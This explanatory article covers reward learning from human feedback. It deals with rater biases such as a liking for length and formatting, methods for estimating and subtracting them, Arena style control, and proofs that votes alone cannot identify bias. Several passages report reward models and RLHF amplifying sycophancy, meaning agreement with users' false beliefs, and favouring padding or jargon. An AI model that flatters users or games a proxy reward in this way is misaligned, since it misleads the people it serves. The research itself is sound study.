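# Separating true preference from rater bias in reward learning

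## Human feedback and the idea of subtracting rater bias

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from evidence such as comparisons between two answers, numerical ratings or ordinary actions. Developers use these methods when nobody can write the goal as a formula. For example, most people can pick the better of two summaries even though no formula defines a good one. The methods turn such judgements into a numerical score, called the reward, and developers then train an AI system to maximise it.

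Raters, whom many papers call annotators or labellers, supply the evidence. Their choices reflect both the quality of an answer and tendencies that a developer may not want to reward. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions a liking for long answers, for certain formatting and for answers that agree with the user, as well as a habit of judging a text by its opening. One remedy is to include such a tendency in the mathematical model of the rater, estimate its size and subtract it. This works only if the data are enough to separate the tendency from quality, and it requires someone to decide that the tendency is a bias.

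### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early case, InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a language model whose final layer they replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer.

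In the last stage, the reward model replaces the human rater. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model this stage started with, called the reference policy, because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those raters compared.

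RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. As Lambert describes it, developers also fine-tune models on example answers and train them on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics. Preference training mostly shapes style and subtle qualities that are hard to quantify, and it is in judging these that a rater's liking for length or a confident tone is hardest to distinguish from good judgement.

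To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs a rule that connects them. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's score minus B's score equals the natural logarithm of the odds that A is chosen over B. If A wins 62% of votes and B wins 38%, the odds on A are about 1.63 to 1. The natural logarithm of 1.63 is about 0.5, so A's score is about 0.5 higher than B's. A lead of 0 means an even split, and leads of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to 73%, 88% and 95% of votes. Separate influences on a choice can be added together as log-odds, but not as percentages. Only score differences matter, so adding the same constant to every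 score leaves the predicted vote shares unchanged.

Training finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. For each comparison, the loss that training reduces is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the other answer, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Over many votes on similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the predicted share of votes matches the observed share. If raters choose the longer answer 62% of the time, a well-fitted reward model scores it about 0.5 points higher, whatever the raters' reasons were.

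Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known solution to the RLHF problem. For a given reward, the best policy gives each answer its probability under the reference policy multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the policy:

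reward = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference policy) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The resulting loss trains the policy directly by raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Anything that sways the raters therefore affects the policy's probabilities, with no reward model in between that developers could inspect or correct.

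### The additive bias model

Both methods treat a vote as a noisy measurement of quality. The bias models discussed in this literature add a term for something else. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, split the score from a reward model into an underlying reward and a bias that depends on one measurable characteristic of the answer, such as its length. In their version the bias may follow any smooth curve. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, use a simpler form and place it in the rater:

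perceived score = target reward + bias coefficient × declared attribute

The target reward is the score the modeller wants to recover. The declared attribute is a feature whose influence on raters the modeller has chosen to treat as bias. It must be measurable. Ferrara and colleagues, for instance, count an answer as long when it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the answer it is compared with. The bias coefficient is how far the attribute shifts a rater's choice, in log-odds. The rater's vote follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, applied to perceived scores.

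Suppose that a short answer is better than a long one by 0.5, and that raters favour length by 1.0.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Declared attribute (1 if long) | 0 | 1 |
| Bias coefficient × attribute | 0 | 1.0 |
| Perceived score | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The long answer leads by 0.5 in perceived score and wins 62% of the votes. Subtracting the bias of 1.0 puts it 0.5 behind, and it would win 38%. The correction changes the winner because the gap in quality is smaller than the length bias. If the short answer had been better by 1.5, it would have won 62% of the biased vote, and the subtraction would have raised its share to 82%. When both answers are long, or both are short, the bias term cancels and the vote depends only on target reward.

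The arithmetic is simple once the coefficient is known, but a modeller who set it to 0 would read the same 62% as evidence that the long answer is better by 0.5, and one who set it to 2.0 would conclude that the short answer is better by 1.5. All three readings fit the votes equally well. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone are not enough to determine which reading is right when every answer has its own free quality score.

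Papers often call the target reward the "true reward" or "true preference". *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), for example, distinguishes a true reward from the learned proxy used in training. "True" is a disputed modelling term here. Nobody observes a true reward, and there may be no stable number behind the votes. Lambert points out that people's preferences can shift as they label successive examples, and that the visual display of the options affects their choices. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on a French site where users compare chatbots, concludes that presentation, including length and layout, may be part of a good answer, a separate influence on the voter, or both. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than any broader notion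 of human values.

### Random error, shared bias and amplification

Raters also make mistakes that don't consistently favor one kind of answer. They misread an answer, click the wrong button or choose almost at random between two that seem equally good. These errors average out over many votes. With 100 votes on pairs like the one above, the observed share for the long answer would typically fall within about 5 percentage points of 62%. With 10,000 votes, the margin shrinks to about half a point.

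Those votes still converge on 62%, though the share without the bias is 38%, so more data only make the estimate more precise around the wrong figure. Xu and colleagues state the general result that if raters share a bias that the fitted model leaves out, each answer's estimated score settles on its quality plus its bias, and further comparisons do not remove the error. They also demonstrate this with language models as the raters, a common substitute for people. Each test pool held 30 answers, five of them fully correct, and the experimenters padded some answers with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B as judge, a ranking that ignored the bias found only half of the five correct answers, and additional comparisons did not help.

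Agreement between raters does not rule out a shared bias either, because a shared bias also produces agreement. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which they call quite high. If two answers were equally good but differed in length, unbiased raters choosing independently would agree half the time, while raters with a common bias of 1.0 towards length would agree 61% of the time.

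Training can then turn an answer's moderate lead in the votes into a policy that almost always writes that answer. Suppose the reference policy writes the long and the short answer equally often, and the reward model has learned the raters' 0.5 lead for the long one. By the formula behind DPO, training multiplies the odds on the long answer by e^(0.5/β). At β = 1, the trained policy would write it 62% of the time, matching the votes. At β = 0.1, a weaker penalty, the odds become about 148 to 1, and the long answer appears more than 99% of the time. Training on the target reward with the same β would have made the short answer just as dominant. Optimisation is useful because it amplifies real quality differences in this way, but it also amplifies the part of the score that came from bias.

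Ferrara and colleagues reproduced this effect under controlled conditions. They took a public set of prompts and answers and ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and an ethnicity. Sixty simulated annotators voted on the pairs with a planted average bias of about 1.0 in log-odds towards certain names. The policy was initially equally likely to sign with a name from any group, but after DPO it put a probability of 0.96 on the favoured kind of name. Because the experimenters planted the bias, we know what training amplified, but we can't be as sure with feedback from real raters.

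In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models for sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The endorsing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The team then had a model write several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Increasing the number of candidate answers, and so optimising harder for reward, raised sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and lowered it on the others.

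They trace that sign back to the raters using the average log-odds by which raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, a statistic that suits the additive model. This average can differ in direction from a simple majority. If the agreeing response gets 60% of votes in nine pairs but only 1% in a tenth, it wins nine of the ten pairs, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative because its loss in the tenth is so lopsided. The reference policy also matters, because if it already corrects the user almost every time, weak optimisation has little sycophancy to amplify.

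### Feedback in the form of actions

People also reveal preferences without being asked to compare answers, such as when they choose a restaurant, click on an article or take one route home instead of another. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain such behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good actions. Lambert notes that reward modelling for language models addresses the same high-level problem, although the two fields have developed largely separately.

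Researchers usually assume that people act almost optimally, with some random error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a version of this assumption in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(α × expected utility). Expected utility includes both immediate and future consequences, and α measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With only two actions available, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with α times expected utility as the score.

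Evans and colleagues object that people depart systematically from optimal behaviour. Their example is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. A model that treats this behaviour as near-optimal will infer that the person values smoking. It may still predict the next cigarette very well, so good prediction doesn't prove that the inferred reward is correct.

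In cases like this the bias is in the planner, the process by which a person turns preferences into actions. It may be a false belief about the world, or a pull towards immediate rewards strong enough to make people abandon their own plans. A constant bonus for one attribute, as in the length example, does not capture this, because the effect of a planning error depends on the situation and on what the person expects to do next. Evans and colleagues instead model the flawed planning and infer preferences, beliefs and biases together from the observed actions. Under such a model, a detour past a closed noodle shop can be evidence that someone likes noodles, if they did not know it was closed.

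## Measuring which features sway raters

Before subtracting raters' tendency to favour a feature of an answer, such as its length, a modeller has to measure how strong that tendency is. One way is to use regression on existing votes to estimate how strongly the feature is associated with winning. The other is to change the feature deliberately and see whether people's choices change. Regression is easy to run on many thousands of real conversations, but the feature may only occur alongside whatever the voters liked. An experiment avoids that problem if the experimenter can change one feature without changing others.

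### Style control on Arena

The best-known regression comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a public website that ranks language models. A visitor writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking, scoring each language model rather than each answer. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, describes how the site adjusts those scores for style.

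The group counts four features of every answer. They are its length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each vote and each feature, it then computes a relative difference:

relative difference = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The group also standardises the differences, so that one unit is one standard deviation for every feature. It then adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

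log-odds that A wins = score of A's model − score of B's model + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × header difference + γ₃ × list difference + γ₄ × bold difference

The fit estimates the model scores and the four style coefficients, written γ, together. A positive γ for length means that a model tends to do better than its score predicts when its answer is the longer one. Because each model has its own score, a tendency of good models to write longer answers would not by itself explain a positive γ.

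LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models have equal scores and one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the longer answer would get 56% of the votes. The same difference in any one type of formatting would move the share by less than one percentage point. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficients rose to 0.111 for lists, 0.044 for headers and 0.056 for bold text. Long answers tend to contain more formatting, so without length in the regression, the formatting coefficients include part of the association between length and votes.

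The adjustment left the top two models in place and moved many others. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. The rankings also depend on which features are controlled for, as Claude 3 Opus would have been 14th with a control for length alone and 8th with a control for formatting alone.

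In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues at Arena extended the method to emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They had a language model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and also counted emojis. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The next largest in size was −0.043, for a negative tone, while a very positive tone had 0.029. Emojis made almost no difference. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

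Chen and colleagues also published unadjusted win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and like it when it does. A single coefficient for tone averages these requests together with those where users didn't ask for a harsh answer.

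### The same regression elsewhere

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RSI Arena* that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. In October 2026 they applied the method to votes of their own. Ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model, and people at a conference and online compared the assistants' answers without knowing which was which. Each agent then received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it, and then people voted again. The team used Arena's features and formula, so their coefficients are on the same scale as Arena's. The brackets give 95% intervals.

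| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Arena, 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

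The RSI Arena intervals are wide because the two fits use only 795 and 1,096 votes. Arena's coefficient for length falls inside both intervals, but its coefficient for lists falls outside both. Using Arena's coefficients to correct the RSI Arena votes would therefore have subtracted too little for lists. The coefficient for bold text went from clearly positive to zero within days, as the assistants and the questions changed.

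The longer answer still won 72% of the decisive raw votes in the first round. Its share was 57% when the two answers were similar in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Style control reduced the gap between the best and worst of the ten assistants from 365 rating points to 208. (A 100-point lead corresponds to 64% of votes.) The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose median answer was 61 tokens, gained 91 points from the adjustment but still ranked last.

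That assistant's results also suggest that the adjustment may leave some length bias in the ratings. In the second round, its median answer was 508 tokens long, and its deficit against a reference model shrank from 207 points to 35, even though these ratings already discount length. Perhaps the longer answers were better, since 61 tokens is too short for many questions, or perhaps using the same coefficient for all answers corrects too little for length when an answer is very short.

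The French study *What Wins a Vote?*, dated 30 September 2026, supports the suspicion that the effect of length is uneven. It covers about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the researchers standardised the raw difference in length between two answers, while Arena uses the relative difference.

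With so many votes, the French team could also test how far each estimate depends on the rest of the regression. For bold text, one standard deviation went with:

- 27.0% higher odds of winning when bold was the only style feature in the regression;
- 19.0% when the regression also contained headers, lists, emojis and code blocks;
- 11.0% when it also contained length and several measures of language.

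Without a score for each model, the figure for bold text would have been 29.1%, because models that use a lot of bold text also tend to win for other reasons. In the full regression, the figure for length was 8.3%, which was lower than for bold text and about half the 16.8% for variety of vocabulary. Arena does not measure variety of vocabulary. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange and 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several, though people who continue a conversation may differ from those who stop.

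The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. The researchers compared the rankings with seven benchmarks of ability that don't rely on votes. If the full adjustment had removed only bias, one might expect it to raise the correlation with these benchmarks, but it lowered the correlation on six of them. Adjusting for formatting alone lowered it slightly on all seven, though none of these differences was statistically clear. So there is no sign that the adjusted ranking measures ability better, but the benchmarks covered only 10 to 38 of the models and missed some of those that moved most.

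### Why a style coefficient is not yet a bias

Style and quality vary together, which is a problem for all these regressions. In an example from LMSYS, one answer to a reasoning question explains its steps, which makes it longer and may also make it more likely to be right. The score for each model does not remove this problem, because it captures only the model's average quality, and the same model may explain itself well on one question and hardly at all on the next.

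A little algebra shows what the coefficient contains. Let b be the bias coefficient for length, and let δ be the amount by which quality rises, within a model's own answers, for each unit of extra length. Leaving other features aside, the votes follow:

log-odds that A wins = difference in model scores + (b + δ) × length difference

The regression estimates only the sum b + δ. Arena's 0.249 could come from raters who like length for its own sake (b = 0.249, δ = 0) or from raters who don't care about length but reward the better content of longer answers (b = 0, δ = 0.249). If longer answers instead tend to have worse content, for example because models pad the answers they get wrong, δ is negative and the real bias is larger than 0.249. Subtracting the whole coefficient is right only in the first case, and we can't tell which case holds by collecting more votes of the same kind.

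Some features avoid this difficulty. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced corrections for two biases in votes from a new source, ordinary one-model chats that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. The first was a preference for the answer on the left. If a site assigns sides at random, position is unrelated to quality, so δ is zero and the coefficient measures the bias directly. The second was an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. This case is less clear, because such a model may also continue the conversation more smoothly.

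Length and layout don't vary at random unless an experimenter randomises them. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials, and the French team recommends showing voters the same content with different formatting.

### Reversing the length difference

In an experiment on length, Yang, Chen and colleagues (*JUDGMENTBENCH*, 2026) had a language model carry out 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client memo, at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. They set the level through instructions about depth, precision and other virtues. Practising lawyers then compared the outputs in pairs and chose the higher-level one 66.9% of the time.

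However, the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. A lawyer who chose by quality would have voted almost the same way as one who chose by length, so no regression on these votes could distinguish the two motives.

The team therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge pairs they had seen before, with the length difference reversed. It kept the excellent output and generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent output by about as much as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent memo had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new weaker memo would have about 2,000. Across 300 such judgements, the share won by the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The 95% interval for the drop is 11 to 41 percentage points.

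Yang and colleagues then split the original result into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q, assuming that the reversal changes only the sign of L:

share before = 50% + Q + L

share after = 50% + Q − L

L is half the drop, about 13 points, and Q is the rest of the original lead, 7 points. About two thirds of the lead was therefore associated with length. Both estimates are rough, with intervals of 6 to 21 points for L and 1 to 13 points for Q. In log-odds, the scale of the additive bias model, the same calculation gives about 0.56 for length and 0.30 for everything else.

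The reversal breaks the link between length and the intended level of quality, which no regression on the first set of votes could do. But it does not show that 0.56 is a bias. A weaker memo that grows from 1,000 to 2,000 words may gain useful analysis as well as padding, and requiring a certain word count may change its quality in other ways, so δ in the algebra above may still be above zero.

The original votes also raise the question of whether the bias term should grow with every extra word or only record which output is longer. The lawyers' preference for the better, longer output did not grow reliably with the gap in length. It was 64% in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest gaps (up to 337 words) and 66% in the quarter with the largest (over 960). They may have responded more to which memo was longer than to how much longer it was. A yes-or-no attribute would suit that pattern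 better, but the RSI Arena votes, with their far larger differences in relative length, did show a steady rise.

### People and reward models on the same pairs

An experimenter can isolate padding more closely by rewriting an answer to say the same thing at greater length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this kind of rewriting to test five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In their jargon example, a remark about healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrite the result to weaken it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so the traces that rewriting leaves should not favour either.

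Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The raters were paid participants from an online panel, except for vagueness, where the questions needed expertise and three of the researchers did the judging. The team put the same pairs to four public reward models and found large differences:

| Feature | Pairs in which people preferred the version with more of it | Pairs in which reward models did |
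|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

The human percentages rest on about 90 clear majorities per feature, so their margin of error is about eight to ten points, much less than the gaps in the table. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated weakly and negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and positively with a reward model's (+0.36).

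These people disliked extra length, whereas the Arena regression gives length a clearly positive coefficient. The two findings are compatible because a longer answer on Arena usually contains more, while the rewriter had instructions to lengthen the text and change nothing else. The panel also had to justify each choice in writing, so they may have read more carefully than a casual visitor. Still, a positive coefficient in observed votes doesn't prove that raters like padding, and they may even dislike it.

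The table also shows why raters and reward models have to be measured separately. A reward model doesn't always copy its preferences from the people whose choices it learned from. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked this in 2,500 comparisons from the data behind their four reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon may come with expertise in natural answers, but a reward model that learns to value the jargon itself will still do so when an experimenter adds it to a plain answer. This explanation doesn't work for length. Choices in the training data were related to length in much the same way as the panel's choices, so the reward models' preference for long answers can't be a simple copy of the choices they learned from.

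Reward models do not exaggerate every human tendency either. They chose the more structured version about as often as people did, and the more sycophantic version slightly less often. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges chose the more sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

These differences matter when someone tries to remove a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the reward models extra training on pairs in which the worse answer had been rewritten to contain more of a feature. When they did this for length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' preference for the longer version fell from 60.1% to 45.2% and for jargon from 47.5% to just over 23%, much closer to the human figures. The same training for structure and sycophancy, which the models had not overvalued, made them disagree with people slightly more often, though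 both increases were within the margin of error. All five preferences fell, so the team needed the human judgements to see whether each drop brought the models closer to people.

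## What votes can and cannot settle

Style regressions on votes produce a coefficient for length, but experiments suggest that raters' own liking for length can be much smaller than this coefficient, or even negative. Xu and colleagues prove that neither more votes nor a better model can close this gap when every answer has its own free quality score, because changes in the quality scores can then offset a change in the bias coefficient and leave every predicted vote the same. In statistical terms, the votes do not identify the bias coefficient.

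### How quality and bias trade places

In the earlier example, raters chose a long answer over a short one in 62% of votes. Suppose they also compare both with an answer of medium length, and let the declared attribute be 0 for the short answer, 0.5 for the medium one and 1 for the long one. The medium answer beats the short one with 57% of votes, and the long answer beats the medium one with 55%. Every row of this table predicts exactly these three shares:

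| Bias coefficient | Quality of short answer | Quality of medium answer | Quality of long answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | Long |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Long |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | Medium |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | Short |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.0 | Short |

In the top row, the long answer wins because it is excellent, even though raters dislike length. In the bottom row, the long answer is poor and wins only because raters favor length.

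The proof is short. Write q for an answer's quality, x for its attribute and b for the bias coefficient.

1. A's lead over B in perceived score is (qA − qB) + b(xA − xB).
2. Pick any number δ. Add δ × x to the quality of every answer and subtract δ from b.
3. The new lead is (qA − qB) + δ(xA − xB) + (b − δ)(xA − xB). The two terms with δ cancel, which leaves the old lead.

The predicted share of votes depends only on the lead, so the shift leaves it unchanged for every pair. Choosing different pairs or collecting more votes therefore cannot reveal the shift. The votes do determine the sum q + b × x for each answer, up to a constant common to all answers. Xu and colleagues call this sum the apparent quality.

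The proof holds for any rater whose votes follow the additive model. However, Xu and colleagues used language models as judges in all their experiments, so their figures for the strength of a bias don't carry over to people.

The team also looked for the missing information in real verdicts. For each of 48 pools of answers, they tried a range of bias coefficients, refitted the quality scores each time, and calculated the probability of the verdicts under the best fit. The logarithm of that probability was the same to four decimal places across the range. The largest pools had 6,320 comparisons, 26 times as many as the smallest, but were no more informative about the coefficient. Xu and colleagues write that psychometricians have long known about this problem, but that people who correct AI judges still report the coefficient as if they had measured it.

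### How a prior picks one split

Software that fits the additive model nevertheless reports a single coefficient, because the model usually includes a prior. A prior states, before anyone looks at the votes, which values are more plausible than others. Xu and colleagues use a common choice, bell curves centred on zero for every quality score and for the bias coefficient. Among the splits that fit the votes equally well, the software reports the one with the highest prior plausibility. The team derived a formula for the result:

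estimated bias coefficient = covariance of apparent quality and attribute / (variance of attribute + shrinkage term)

The shrinkage term pulls the estimate towards zero, but its effect is negligible with many answers or a loose prior on the coefficient. Without it, the formula gives the slope of a line fitted to apparent quality against length. In the three-answer example, the covariance is 0.083 and the variance is 0.167, so the estimate is 0.5. This is the middle row of the table, where quality and length are uncorrelated.

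The prior therefore amounts to assuming that quality and the attribute are unrelated. In the original example, the raters' bias was 1.0 and longer answers were worse. The estimate of 0.5 removes half of that bias and ranks the medium answer first instead of the short one. The same votes could have come from unbiased raters if longer answers had been better. The estimate would still have been 0.5, and the correction would have removed real quality. Xu and colleagues also tried letting the software learn how loose the prior should be, but this only replaces one assumption with another.

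How much harm a wrong assumption does depends on the task. The team simulated how many of the truly best answers a ranking would find with and without the correction. The correction helped most when quality and the attribute were uncorrelated, and its benefit fell steadily as the correlation rose. In the standard setting, with 30 answers and a bias of 1.0, it began to do harm at a correlation of 0.50. That threshold fell to 0.22 when the bias was only 0.5, or when there were only 15 answers, and rose to 0.60 when the bias was 3.0. The threshold is higher for a strong bias because removing the bias helps more than losing some real quality hurts. A modeller cannot apply these thresholds in practice, because calculating the correlation requires already knowing the quality scores.

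The same pattern appears with real AI judges:

- **Length unrelated to quality.** In the team's test pools with padded answers, described earlier, length had nothing to do with quality. With Llama-3.1-8B as judge, the correction raised the share of the best answers found from 50% to 82%. Four other inexpensive judges gained 20 to 27 percentage points, though only one of those gains was statistically clear. Most of the stronger judges already found every one of the best answers, so there was nothing to correct.
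- **Length related to quality.** In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries scored by people, longer summaries tended to get higher scores. The correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. In Nectar, which uses rankings by GPT-4, the share fell from 58% to 52%. GPT-4 itself rewards detail, however, so the Nectar result may partly reflect a bias in the standard of comparison.
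- **No bias to remove.** With a simulated unbiased judge, the correction lowered the share from 86% to 79%, since the model attributed some chance variation in quality to bias.

### Why chatbot rankings do yield a coefficient

Arena's regression can estimate a length coefficient without a prior because it gives each chatbot a single score for all its answers. If each answer had its own score, a loop of comparisons would give no information about the coefficient. For three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A would sum to zero whatever the coefficient was, because the quality scores and the length differences both cancel when the loop returns to A.

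Now let A, B and C be chatbots, which write a new answer each time. A's answer may be one unit longer than B's in the first vote, B's one unit longer than C's in the second, and C's one unit longer than A's in the third. The chatbots' scores still cancel, but the length differences add up to 3, so the sum of the log-odds is three times the coefficient. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) shows that, in general, the data identify the coefficients unless a fixed bonus for each competitor could reproduce the effect of some combination of the features. Home advantage in sport can be identified because a team plays both at home and away.

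As the previous section showed, this coefficient measures bias alone only if a chatbot's longer and shorter answers are equally good on average. The votes can't test this assumption, because that would require giving each answer its own score, which would bring back the original problem of separating quality from bias.

Reward models are closer to the case with free scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reward model learns one function that scores any answer from its text, whereas a chatbot ranking estimates one number per chatbot. A neural network can work out an answer's length from its text, so it can add δ × length to its scores. If a modeller adds a separate length term, the network can offset any change in that term, so votes cannot tell the two apart, as with quality and bias above.

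Position bias is easier to separate. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) model each AI judge's tendency to favour the first or second answer and prove when comparisons identify it. If A appears first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, the log-odds for the first-shown answers add up to three times the position bias. The simplest way to get the same information is to show one pair in both orders, which they did with 21 AI judges in more than 410,000 judgements.

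### What a guarantee assumes

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, treat a text as the product of hidden factors, such as its topic, tone and accuracy. They prove that a learning method can recover the factors that are free of a bias, and they train a reward model on those factors alone. The proof is compatible with the result of Xu and colleagues because it rests on additional assumptions.

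In the first version of the theorem, the modeller names the unwanted attribute, such as length. Ng and colleagues define a factor as bias-free if it is statistically independent of that attribute. They also assume that the text preserves all the information in the hidden factors, and that the biased factors vary enough with length for a method to detect them. Under these assumptions, the method is guaranteed to find the factors that are independent of length. But if thorough answers tend to be longer, thoroughness is not independent of length, and the method discards it. The prior makes a similar assumption about quality, but the theorem includes it in the definition of bias-free.

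Preference votes could not confirm that the bias-free factors are the ones people value. The method also finds those factors without the votes, from the texts and their lengths alone, and then uses the votes to train the reward model.

The second version doesn't require anyone to name the attribute, and relies on differences between raters. Each rater responds to some of the hidden factors, and the theorem shows how to recover those that all raters share, if raters' weights and the texts vary enough. Ng and colleagues need two more assumptions to conclude that the shared factors are the bias-free ones: every rater must respond to every genuine factor, and no unwanted factor can influence all of them. They state that a bias common to all raters would be indistinguishable from a real preference. If all five raters liked length but only four cared about accuracy, the method would keep length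 and drop accuracy.

Votes can show which factors the raters have in common, but not whether a common factor is a virtue or a bias. The second version therefore deals with individual quirks but not the shared biases that cause most of the problems in reward learning.

The experiments on text tested only the version with a named attribute, using small language models and biases that the team had planted. In one, the phrase "Yes, you are right." appeared mostly with correct answers during training but was a less reliable sign of correctness in the tests. In the hardest test, the new reward model chose the right answer 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. This is good evidence that the method can ignore an attribute already known to be irrelevant, but with real feedback, someone still has to establish that it is irrelevant.

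### Raters who disagree about what is neutral

Disagreement between raters leaves another gap, even when the system records who gave each rating. Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, asks volunteers to rate short notes that correct or add context to posts. It aims to show notes that people of different political views find helpful. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, analyse the model at its core, which in simplified form is:

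rating = quality of the note + reviewer's ideology × note's leaning

Reviewers and notes each have an ideology score, negative for left and positive for right. Reviewers give extra credit to notes that lean their way, except that a reviewer with a score of 0 rates by quality alone. The team's example has three reviewers and two notes: note A, which leans left (−1), and note B, which leans right (+1).

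| | Original values | Values after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ideologies of the three reviewers | −0.5, 0, 2 | −1.5, −1, 1 |
| Quality of note A | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Quality of note B | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Ratings of note A | 1.3, 0.8, −1.2 | 1.3, 0.8, −1.2 |
| Ratings of note B | 0.1, 0.6, 2.6 | 0.1, 0.6, 2.6 |

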